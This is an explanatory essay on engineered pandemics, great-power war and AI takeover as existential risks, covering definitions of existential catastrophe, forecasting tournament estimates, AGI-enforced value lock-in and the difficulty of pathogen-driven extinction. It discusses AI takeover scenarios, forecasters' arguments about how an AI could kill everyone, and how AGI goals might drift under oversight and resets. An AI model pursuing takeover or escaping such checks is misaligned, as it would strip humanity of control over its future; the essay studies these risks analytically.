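# Engineered Pandemics, Great-Power War and AI Takeover as Threats to Humanity's Long-Run Options

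## Why some catastrophes are thought to matter for the distant future

Philosophers, forecasters and grant-makers often study engineered pandemics, wars between great powers and AI takeover (AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes) together. Each could kill a very large number of people, and could also determine which futures are possible for the survivors for centuries or much longer. The death toll is a poor guide to whether a disaster would have this lasting effect.

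According to an essay by Nick Beckstead for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people (3–5% of the world's population), and the Second World War killed 40 to 85 million (2–4%). Population, science and incomes kept growing after the pandemic, and most of the world recovered from the war. If the war had ended with one of the Axis governments permanently in control of every country, about as many people might have died, but who ruled, what the rulers valued and how everyone lived would have been different in every later century.

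### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a substantial fraction of the world's population or disrupts civilization more than anything in history, whether or not its effects last. The influenza and the war arguably don't meet this definition. Beckstead has in mind events that kill hundreds of millions of people. The nearest precedent on his list is the Black Death, which killed perhaps 17–45% of the people then alive, long before modern economic growth began.

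Extinction is the death of every human being. It need not end all civilization, since another intelligent species or AI systems might carry on.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or anything else that permanently and drastically destroys that life's potential for desirable development. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the first part is worded this way. The extinction has to be premature because physics will eventually end human life whatever anyone does. "Humanity" would be too narrow, since it would be no disaster in itself if our descendants slowly evolved into a different species.

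The second half of the definition covers disasters that leave survivors, and each of the three dangers could cause one. A pandemic could leave scattered subsistence farmers whose descendants never rebuild an advanced civilization. A war could end with a totalitarian government permanently controlling the whole world. AI systems could take over and keep people alive and fed, but leave them no way to regain control.

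Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches what he calls technological maturity, roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible. A humanity that remained subsistence farmers forever would be an example. The third is flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a dismal and irreparable form, such as a world dictatorship with ever-improving technology. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then wrecks them. The classes are defined by how far development gets and what it produces, so a single cause can lead to several of them. A nuclear war might end in extinction, stagnation or tyranny, depending on who survives and what they have left.

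### The trouble with "potential"

The second half of Bostrom's definition depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves tries three readings. On the most literal reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so potential in this sense has not fallen. The takeover would therefore not count as an existential catastrophe, which is surely the wrong answer.

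One might instead measure potential by how well things would go if people did the best they could from now on. Greaves rejects this as well, since many of the outcomes people fear, permanent dictatorship among them, are bad precisely because nobody expects humanity to act that well. She settles on expected value, the average worth of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

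E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction (she mentions 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable). In words, the event has to destroy most of what extinction would destroy. Suppose the future was worth 100 units in expectation, and that extinction and a lasting dictatorship are each worth about zero. A 1% chance of escape leaves an expected value of 1. The takeover has cost 99 units out of 100 and passes on either choice of α.

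The phrase "given C" can also be read in more than one way. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has secretly used advanced AI to make itself permanent, while the population still hopes to bring it down. If the truth leaks out, everybody's estimate of how good the future will be falls sharply. If "given C" is read as ordinary conditional probability, the leak therefore counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers only what an event would bring about, not what one would learn from hearing of it. On that reading, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and the leak only reveals it.

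The loss has to be very probable but need not be certain, and it can go unnoticed at the time. A formula based only on expected value does not require the loss to be permanent, so a brief episode of suffering on an astronomical scale could satisfy it. Greaves allows that one might require permanence to exclude such cases, on the grounds that the realistic dangers are all lasting.

The formula also uses extinction as its benchmark, which makes sense only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers doubt that it would be. They may think that we owe little to people who will never exist, that preventing suffering has strong priority over creating happiness, or that humans do more harm than good to other animals. Greaves points out that even these philosophers would find the broader concept useful, because most of them would still regard a permanent technological tyranny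 as a disaster on the largest scale.

### What is at stake

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. In its strong form, it holds that long-run effects matter most in the most important decisions people face now. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) sets out the usual argument. A typical low estimate of the expected number of future people is 10^16, and nearly all of them would live more than a century from now. If people today can make an existential catastrophe even slightly less likely, and if that effect does not fade, the expected benefit exceeds anything they could achieve for the present century alone. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives.

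Most attempts to influence the distant future look hopeless, because nobody can predict what a given action will do over thousands of years. Greaves and Tarsney treat existential catastrophes as an exception because each has a clear mechanism of lock-in, meaning that far fewer long-run outcomes remain realistically possible afterwards. Their argument therefore supports spending considerably more on reducing a few technological dangers. It does not by itself show that the far future should govern most decisions, or that a society should devote half its income to it.

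Engineered pandemics, great-power war and AI takeover are on nearly every short list of catastrophes thought to matter for the distant future. They are human-made, and Greaves and Tarsney judge natural dangers less rewarding to work on, mainly because the present risk from them is much smaller. All three could reach every inhabited region within this century. They also seem preventable. Governments can try to avoid great-power conflict, prepare for pandemics and regulate dangerous technologies, and engineers can develop safety tools for AI. These reasons have little to do with how bad the three would be compared with, say, an asteroid impact.

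The three threats differ in what they endanger. A pandemic mainly threatens lives, and any damage to government and science follows from the deaths. A war threatens both lives and political order, since one side usually wins and sets the terms. An AI takeover threatens human control, and it could in principle succeed without killing anyone. A death toll would therefore leave out much of what people fear from a war and might not reflect a takeover at all.

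### Estimates of the probabilities

The best-known figures are still those in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. They are one person's considered judgements and predate the current generation of AI systems.

The largest attempt to gather many people's forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics) and 80 were experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general. They made individual forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and then argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.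 The organisers put the questions on deadly pathogens in a separate survey, without discussion, because they worried that a debate might generate dangerous ideas.

The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results for the Institute and compared them with Ord's figures, and Bridget Williams did the same for biology in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Two newer surveys each cover one risk. The Institute announced a 2024 study of nuclear war in *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, a PR Newswire release, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel the Institute questioned in May and June 2026.

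| Who, and when | Outcome | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | AI | All risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% | 0.1% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.55% | 3% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.38% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | – | 8% | 12% | 20% |
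| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.8% | 4% | 2.1% | 9% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | – | 5% | – | – |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | – | 1% | – | – |
| Experts and superforecasters, 2026 | A major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | – | – | Over 50% | – |

The rows measure different things. The 2026 result, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, concerns a much wider class of events than extinction, so it does not show that forecasters have become a hundred times more worried. Nuclear war is also only a rough proxy for great-power war, which might stay conventional. Ord's estimate covers a broader outcome than the tournament's and a period twenty years longer. He counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a takeover that left eight billion people alive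 but permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe by his definition but would not count in the tournament's extinction question.

That difference may explain some of the gap between Ord's 10% for AI and the experts' 3%, but not why the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, since the experts and superforecasters answered the same question.

Part of the disagreement was substantive. Hadshar reports that teams argued over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any practical means of killing everyone. Doubters pointed to the logistics and to the millions of people living in remote places. Others cited engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once. A follow-up survey partly separates the two disputes. It asked participants for the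 probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to substitute fully for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Estimates rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it seems to reflect disagreement about what advanced AI would do, more than about when it would arrive.

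The gap on biology is harder to explain. The biorisk experts' median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens was a hundred times that of the superforecasters, yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that at least one group may have failed to connect its overall estimate with its estimates for those routes, or that the biorisk experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. I would put no weight on their ranking pathogens above nuclear war, particularly as Williams finds that all the experts together ranked biology last of the three risks.

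The results also depend on who took part. The Institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about these dangers is common in that movement. People who think extinction is far-fetched were presumably less likely to sign up as experts on it. Superforecasters have the opposite weakness, because their record comes from questions where the world mostly carries on as before. There is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or unprecedented events.

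Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, find this puzzling if participants were weighing elusive clues impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. Consistent with that explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

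The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. A reader's tally beneath *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* puts the 5th percentile of the tournament's answers on AI extinction at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%, excluding seven participants. The format of the question may also affect the answers. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but nobody has shown by how much.

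These estimates have no track record, and extinction forecasts never will, because no one would survive to check them. The tournament's organisers therefore scored the long-range answers by how well each participant predicted the others' answers. Participants who scored well tended to give lower risk estimates. This pattern could reflect good judgement, or it could arise because superforecasters are a small community who know one another's views.

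Shorter-term questions have not settled whether to believe experts or superforecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups performed about equally well. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute says it expects the questions due in 2030 to show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. That would be useful but indirect evidence about whom to believe.

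The tournament's figures are also getting old. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a separate study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if language models had gained certain capabilities. This suggests that such forecasts can go out of date quickly.

The participants took the subject seriously despite the low probabilities. Hadshar reports that when the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. In their final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to imagine allocating $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

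## What lock-in is and what could make it possible

Few political arrangements have lasted more than a few centuries, so anyone who fears that a war or an AI takeover could settle who rules for millions of years has to explain why the result would last so much longer. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares present society to hot glass, which may eventually cool and set into a beautiful or deformed shape, or may shatter. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on Crooked Timber, calls three of his claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to run from early plasticity to later rigidity.

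### Two definitions

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would meet this definition, as would many independent groups leaving for space in different directions, if their departure made worldwide coordination permanently impossible.

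They mean the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer, who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Lock-in is therefore a fact about the world, so ordinary people can fail to notice it. In Greaves's case of the secretly permanent dictatorship, lock-in happened at the takeover, because this observer would learn nothing new from the leak.

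They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set. Lock-in need not last forever, so a civilization that kept the same values for a billion years, until it met aliens, would count.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he sets three conditions for an effect to qualify. It could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently, it is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifespan, and it predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future. The last condition excludes trivial cases. If a world government permanently settled which side of the road people drive on, that would end the uncertainty about it but barely change the future's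 value. Finnveden and his co-authors exclude most such cases by focusing on features that are at least somewhat important.

MacAskill regards lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He draws no sharp line between the two, because nothing determines how much uncertainty is "notable". He guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

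Both definitions depart from the everyday idea of a situation that society cannot escape. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* stays closer to that idea, describing lock-in as key aspects of civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. MacAskill objects that rulers may be able to change course but never do so. One of the central cases he wants the concept to cover is a government that could rewrite its laws but leaves them alone for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues object that "impossible to change" doesn't specify who is unable to make the change. An AI system designed to dislike a certain change might be physically able to make it but never do so.

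### Hard cases

An economy that swung between boom and collapse forever would never settle into one condition, so a definition of lock-in as a persisting condition would either exclude it or be so loose that almost anything would count. A definition based on uncertainty handles this case better. The pattern is locked in if the swings could once have ended and now almost certainly won't, even though nobody can predict whether the year 500,000 will bring a boom or a bust. Whether the case also meets MacAskill's conditions depends on how the endless cycle compares with what would probably have happened otherwise.

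A dictator who controls the whole world but might later cede power is harder to classify. If he is likely enough to reflect and step down, the range of values that could eventually prevail may be nearly as wide as before, and global value lock-in has not yet happened. But only his decisions now matter. In Finnveden and colleagues' terms, such a regime can be described as stable against everything except the dictator's own choices. MacAskill thinks the takeover would clearly be path-dependent even if those choices remained open. Dictators often want to entrench themselves, the people most likely to seize power are also more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a ruler who never has to hear opposing arguments is less likely to reconsider. The expected value of the future therefore falls as soon as he takes over, as it does in Greaves's example of a dictatorship that might be overthrown.

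Neither definition requires the outcome to be bad, so a good constitution that nobody can repeal is as locked in as a tyranny. Finnveden and his co-authors concede a related weakness in their definition. It does not distinguish a society that has rashly fixed its first idea of justice, and can no longer correct a mistake, from one that has reflected for so long that it probably won't change its mind, but still could if it found a mistake. The uncertainty is gone in both cases.

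### Optionality and value

Optionality is the range of long-run futures that people can still reach and choose among. Losing some of it is not always bad, since a permanent and effective ban on weapons that could destroy civilization would close off many futures, nearly all of them terrible. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may even be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent. They see merit in institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

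The usual reason for keeping options open is ignorance. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses risks preserving errors that nobody can yet see. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) therefore distinguishes between delaying lock-in and improving it. Governments could delay it by making treaties on space resources or the rights of digital beings expire unless renewed. They could try to improve it by preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that will govern artificial general intelligence (AGI).

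EA Forum's *Option value* defines the term as the value of being able to delay a decision. It traces the idea to finance and environmental economics, where it applies especially to irreversible choices. Option value exists when costs and benefits are uncertain, people will learn more over time, and they are able to wait.

Some longtermists use this to argue for preventing extinction even if one is unsure whether humanity's future will be good. Extinction cannot be undone, but if humanity survives, people can learn more than anyone knows today and still decide later to end civilization, or at least not to spread it through space.

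*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of the main objection, which is that the wrong people may hold the option. If the future goes very badly, it will probably be because cruel or indifferent rulers, or AI systems with no concern for humans, have taken charge, and they are the least likely to reflect carefully and stop. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who conclude that the option value of preventing extinction is small because most of the expected harm comes from such futures.

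The expected value of survival depends heavily on whether people could and would end a bad future. Suppose, for illustration, that the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. If nobody can ever end a bad future, the expected value of survival is 0. If the people in it would always end it, bringing its value to 0, the expected value of survival is 50. If they would end it only one time in ten, the expected value is 5, because the bad future still subtracts 45.

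A ruler may not want the information that would make the option useful. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a permanent dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out so that his preferences would never change. A commenter on the option-value essay expects that even thoughtful, human-controlled societies might endorse harsh retribution, or accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits. Someone who helps keep humanity's options open doesn't control which one humanity chooses, and may hate the choice.

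The objection reduces option value but doesn't eliminate it. Lukas Gloor, also quoted in the essay, thinks option value still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later discoveries could change which dangers look worst. Another commenter notes that the objection concerns only the case for preventing extinction. Someone can accept it and still favour treaties that expire, or anything else that leaves decisions to people who are likely to make them well.

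### Why regimes have not lasted

Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues review why they failed, to see whether the same causes will still apply in the future.

Foreign powers ended some of the most ambitious attempts at lock-in. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier.

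Leaders also die, and their successors never want exactly what they wanted. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Anders Sandberg's analysis of dictators suggests a smaller effect, since without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Both can be right, because a leader's death can change a regime's ideology without ending the regime, and dictators can also lose power while still alive. If Sandberg is right, longer lives alone would not produce very durable governments, because something else usually removes the ruler first.

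Regimes often fall to rebellion. Sometimes the army or security forces stage a coup, or allow one to go ahead. Less often, perhaps, rebels overpower a state whose supporters have stayed loyal. New technology has also changed what people value and which groups prosper. For example, agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

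Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds chaos to the list of reasons societies change, since no government has been able to monitor more than a little of what happens in its territory. He also mentions natural events, such as changes in climate, and deliberate change by elected governments, which mostly try to improve people's lives.

### An AGI-enforced constitution

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove nearly all of these causes. It would then be feasible to build institutions that competently pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years. MacAskill's Forethought essay illustrates the argument by supposing that a single country, company, alliance or world government already dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely.

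The dominant power first has to specify the goal. Written documents are too short to cover cases their writers never imagined, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas created by new technologies. An AGI could discuss a huge number of such cases with the founders and learn what they would have wanted. If scientists learned to emulate whole human brains, the institution could even store the founders' minds and consult them.

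Engineers would also have to solve enough of the alignment problem for the AGI to make enforcing the constitution its own aim. Nobody has yet solved this problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors think this version of it is easier than most, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant power could ban competing systems and test its own for as long as it liked. They expect AI takeover to be more likely than a return to ordinary politics if companies deploy AGI widely before anyone solves the problem.

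The AGI might then enforce the constitution by running the government itself, or engineers might build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. The robots would also prevent anyone from building disloyal ones. A coup needs soldiers willing to turn on the government, and this government would have none. An uprising from outside the government would face loyal machines that far outnumber people and could watch everyone who might organise it.

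Watching everyone would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, or somewhat greater, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, continuous surveillance would cost about $88,000 a year for one person and about $700 trillion for eight billion people, several times what the world economy produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, the bill would be $7 trillion. Computing has historically got about 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, so such a fall could take one decade or several. They also doubt that a regime would have to watch everyone so closely, since it might be enough to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

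The institution then stores copies of the AGI. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent chance p of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that at least two out of three copies are wrong is 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million, and with five copies the chance of a corrupted majority is about one in a hundred million. The copies have to fail independently, so the institution spreads them around the world to prevent a single event, such as a meteor strike, from destroying them all. It can protect computations by running each part several times on different hardware and taking the most common answer. This requires only modest extra computation, since a computation of w operations then takes on the order of w log w operations.

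Stored copies preserve the AGI as it was, but a working AGI has to learn, and its goals may change as it does. The institution would therefore reload the original from time to time to check whether the working AGIs still share its goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and question them. The original would have to learn about a changed world before it could judge anything, and its judgment might depend on how the institution briefed it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest briefing many copies in different ways and having them discuss the question. If an argument reliably led AGIs away from their original values, a cautious institution could forbid them to consider it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or technological progress as a whole.

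AGIs do not age, so the constitution would never have to pass to a successor. Human rulers might escape death too. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who did hand over power to a new generation might be able to choose its preferences. A dictator could then make his population sincerely support him, so he would not need to watch it. The same power could be dangerous in a free society, which might give all its descendants its own moral views, including the mistaken ones.

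New inventions would also matter less, and at technological maturity there would be none left to make. Finnveden and his co-authors find it implausible that any invention before then would favour people with particular values so strongly that a powerless group could defeat a dominant one with unlimited loyal labour.

They argue that lock-in is feasible, but say little about whether anyone would pursue it. They consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that an institution could keep AGIs' goals fixed. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable even for a trillion years.

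### Rivals and the settlement of space

The example leaves out foreign rivals by starting with a single dominant power. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others after AGI, because AI-driven progress could be so fast that a small lead would soon be decisive. If that did not happen, a country could still lock in its own constitution for as long as it kept its share of world power. Two countries could also sign an AGI-enforced treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would uphold it.

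Rivals could also coexist indefinitely if defence were much easier and cheaper than attack. On Earth such periods have been temporary. Castles and trenches protected their occupants until somebody invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill thinks space might be different. If one group could hold a star system against any attacker, even at technological maturity, the first owners could keep their systems for as long as they liked. If systems belonged to whoever claimed them first, the most powerful group when settlement began would end up with nearly everything. If governments auctioned them, nearly everything would go to the richest bidders. Owners might later trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

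The first distribution of resources in space could come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base.

A lasting defensive advantage would fix who owned what, but the owners' values could still change unless each settlement had also dealt with succession, rebellion and changes in its AIs' goals. Alien civilizations might also be strong enough to overcome a settlement's defences, although Finnveden and colleagues expect no encounter with them for billions of years.

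### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very probable that they will stay in power for 10 years. During that time they find ways to make a further 20 years very probable, and during those 20 years they do the same for another 40. If they can use each period to arrange a longer one, a brief hold on power can become indefinite, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

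If each period is twice as long as the last, seventeen periods, beginning with the 10 years, add up to about 1.3 million years. But the risks also accumulate. If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, they would have only a 17% chance of lasting through all seventeen, and they would be certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Indefinite lock-in therefore requires each period to be safer than the one before. Institutions that kept improving their copies and checks might achieve this, but it is hard to see how a dictator who relied on human secret police could.

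Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar gradual process, in which rulers would not have to make the whole effort at the beginning or know which values they wanted to preserve. They might just want to stay alive. If AGI compressed decades of inventions and power struggles into a single year, rulers would need a much more stable world to live out their natural lives. Once they had built it, making it more stable might take little extra effort. The process could also be benign, if humanity first made itself safe and then spent centuries deciding what it wanted.

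The point of no return might therefore come long before anyone could make a regime last a million years. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have passed it. If their country is the first to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and the world then adopts AGI-enforced institutions based on liberal ideas, some of the values in their constitution could last extremely long. This example is better support for the claim that early choices can persist than for the claim that anyone can predict which ones will, since nobody drafting a constitution in 1787 could have foreseen AGI.

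Lock-in might eventually happen even if most governments did not seek it. Karnofsky observes that an open society has to keep avoiding lock-in, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to cause it. If the chance of lock-in were a constant one in a thousand each year, the cumulative probability would be 63% after a thousand years and over 99.99% after ten thousand. The annual chance might fall over time, but Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if it became permanently tiny, society would already have stabilized in at least one respect.

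### Doubts about fixed goals and the end of competition

Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks most of the case would survive without it, because this would still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different, even if billions of years of unpredictable events followed. Giving up lock-in is a large concession for anyone concerned with the long-run trajectory, though, because those later events might undo whatever people achieved now.

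The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last a very long time, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it changes and "rots". Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that AGIs would store their values in a separate module that learning would leave untouched, as some people expect.

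Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's were too, new experience might occasionally shift them. The meaning of a goal can also change when the concepts in it change. Testing might miss a problem that appears only in a situation the AGI could recognise but its testers could not create. They propose supervision, frequent resets, tools for inspecting an AGI's internal workings and, as a last resort, avoiding whatever might cause change. These remedies partly answer Hanson's examples, since few firms could bring back their founders as they were to inspect the current management. But the argument still rests on a list of precautions, and they admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

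They also mention a way drift might be universal. If careful moral reflection leads all minds to similar conclusions, only institutions that refuse to reflect could preserve a wide variety of values.

A regime could take the strictest precautions only if it had no serious rivals. If it banned new ideas or relied on slow, heavily supervised AI, it would risk losing to a rival that did neither. Karnofsky also considers competition the obstacle to lock-in least likely to disappear with better technology, because advanced societies could still attack or threaten one another. Competition might end if the first country to develop the right AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. Hanson doubts that one AI project would pull so far ahead, and he expects any power that did dominate the Earth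 to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Those competitors might keep its values from lasting forever, but a billion years of fixed values would still easily meet the definition of global value lock-in.

Continued competition would not necessarily keep the future open either. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which the most productive and aggressive digital beings win nearly everywhere and do little except strive for resources. The most important features of the far future would then be predictable even though no ruler had planned them, and this would count as lock-in if other outcomes had once been likely. He contrasts this with a future that stays dynamic, perhaps because people took measures to preserve diversity. Such measures face what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson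 thinks these measures may be worse than the competition they are meant to limit, because a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect centuries of reflection could impose its own values, probably much sooner than competition would produce uniform ones.

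## Engineered pandemics and what extinction would close off

Extinction is the simplest form of lock-in because it lasts without any upkeep, whereas a dictatorship has to keep working to preserve itself. An engineered pandemic could in principle cause extinction with technology much closer to today's than an AGI-enforced constitution would need. Most pandemics would leave survivors, though, and Beckstead, in his essay for Open Philanthropy, thinks this is true of engineered ones too. Extinction would require somebody to make a disease far worse than any in history.

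### Natural and designed pathogens

A pathogen has to reach new hosts before its current ones die or recover, so natural selection does not favour killing every host, and there is often a trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how well it spreads. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) conclude in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that nature is unlikely to produce a disease that is as deadly, transmissible and widespread as possible.

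Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have no reason to accept that trade-off. They could design a pathogen to be deadly even if it died out with its victims, and could make further releases after an outbreak faded. But evolution might still favour milder variants once the pathogen was spreading. The designer would also have to get the biology right in far fewer attempts than nature has had.

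At least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the twentieth century, according to the histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use. The Soviet programme ran from 1920 to 1992, continuing for two decades after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. By most accounts it employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists developed agents that were more virulent, harder to diagnose and more resistant to treatment.

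The Soviet case is good evidence that a state can do this work in secret and on an industrial scale, but not that any state has wanted to end humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of no programme that tried to build a weapon capable of it. A state has little ordinary military use for a disease that would probably kill its own population, though they suggest that a government in a more unstable world might want one as a deterrent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction, but it never came close to having the means. No group seems to have had both the motive and the ability so far.

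### The difficulty of killing everyone

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach people on remote islands and other isolated places. Some people it reached would probably have rare genetic resistance. Others would isolate themselves, wear protective equipment, or receive drugs and vaccines once doctors had identified the disease.

To cause extinction, a disease would also have to infect and kill nearly everyone. One that killed everyone it infected, but infected only 95% of the world's eight billion people, would leave 400 million alive. One that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, which would require a disease to kill more than 99.9999% of people.

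Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that these are good reasons to think the risk is small, but point out that disease has wiped out whole species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. They also cite Native American peoples who were exposed to several European diseases at once without immunity. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki 98%.

These precedents are weaker than they look. The rat lived on a single island, so there was no population elsewhere to survive. If the whole world lost the same share of its people as the Western Abenaki did, about 160 million people would still be alive.

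Known diseases have already shown, separately, most of the properties a pandemic would need to cause human extinction. Some kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others have reached almost every human community. No known disease combines these properties with resistance to every countermeasure, but biotechnology might allow somebody to create one that does. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and even then, people the disease never reached would survive it.

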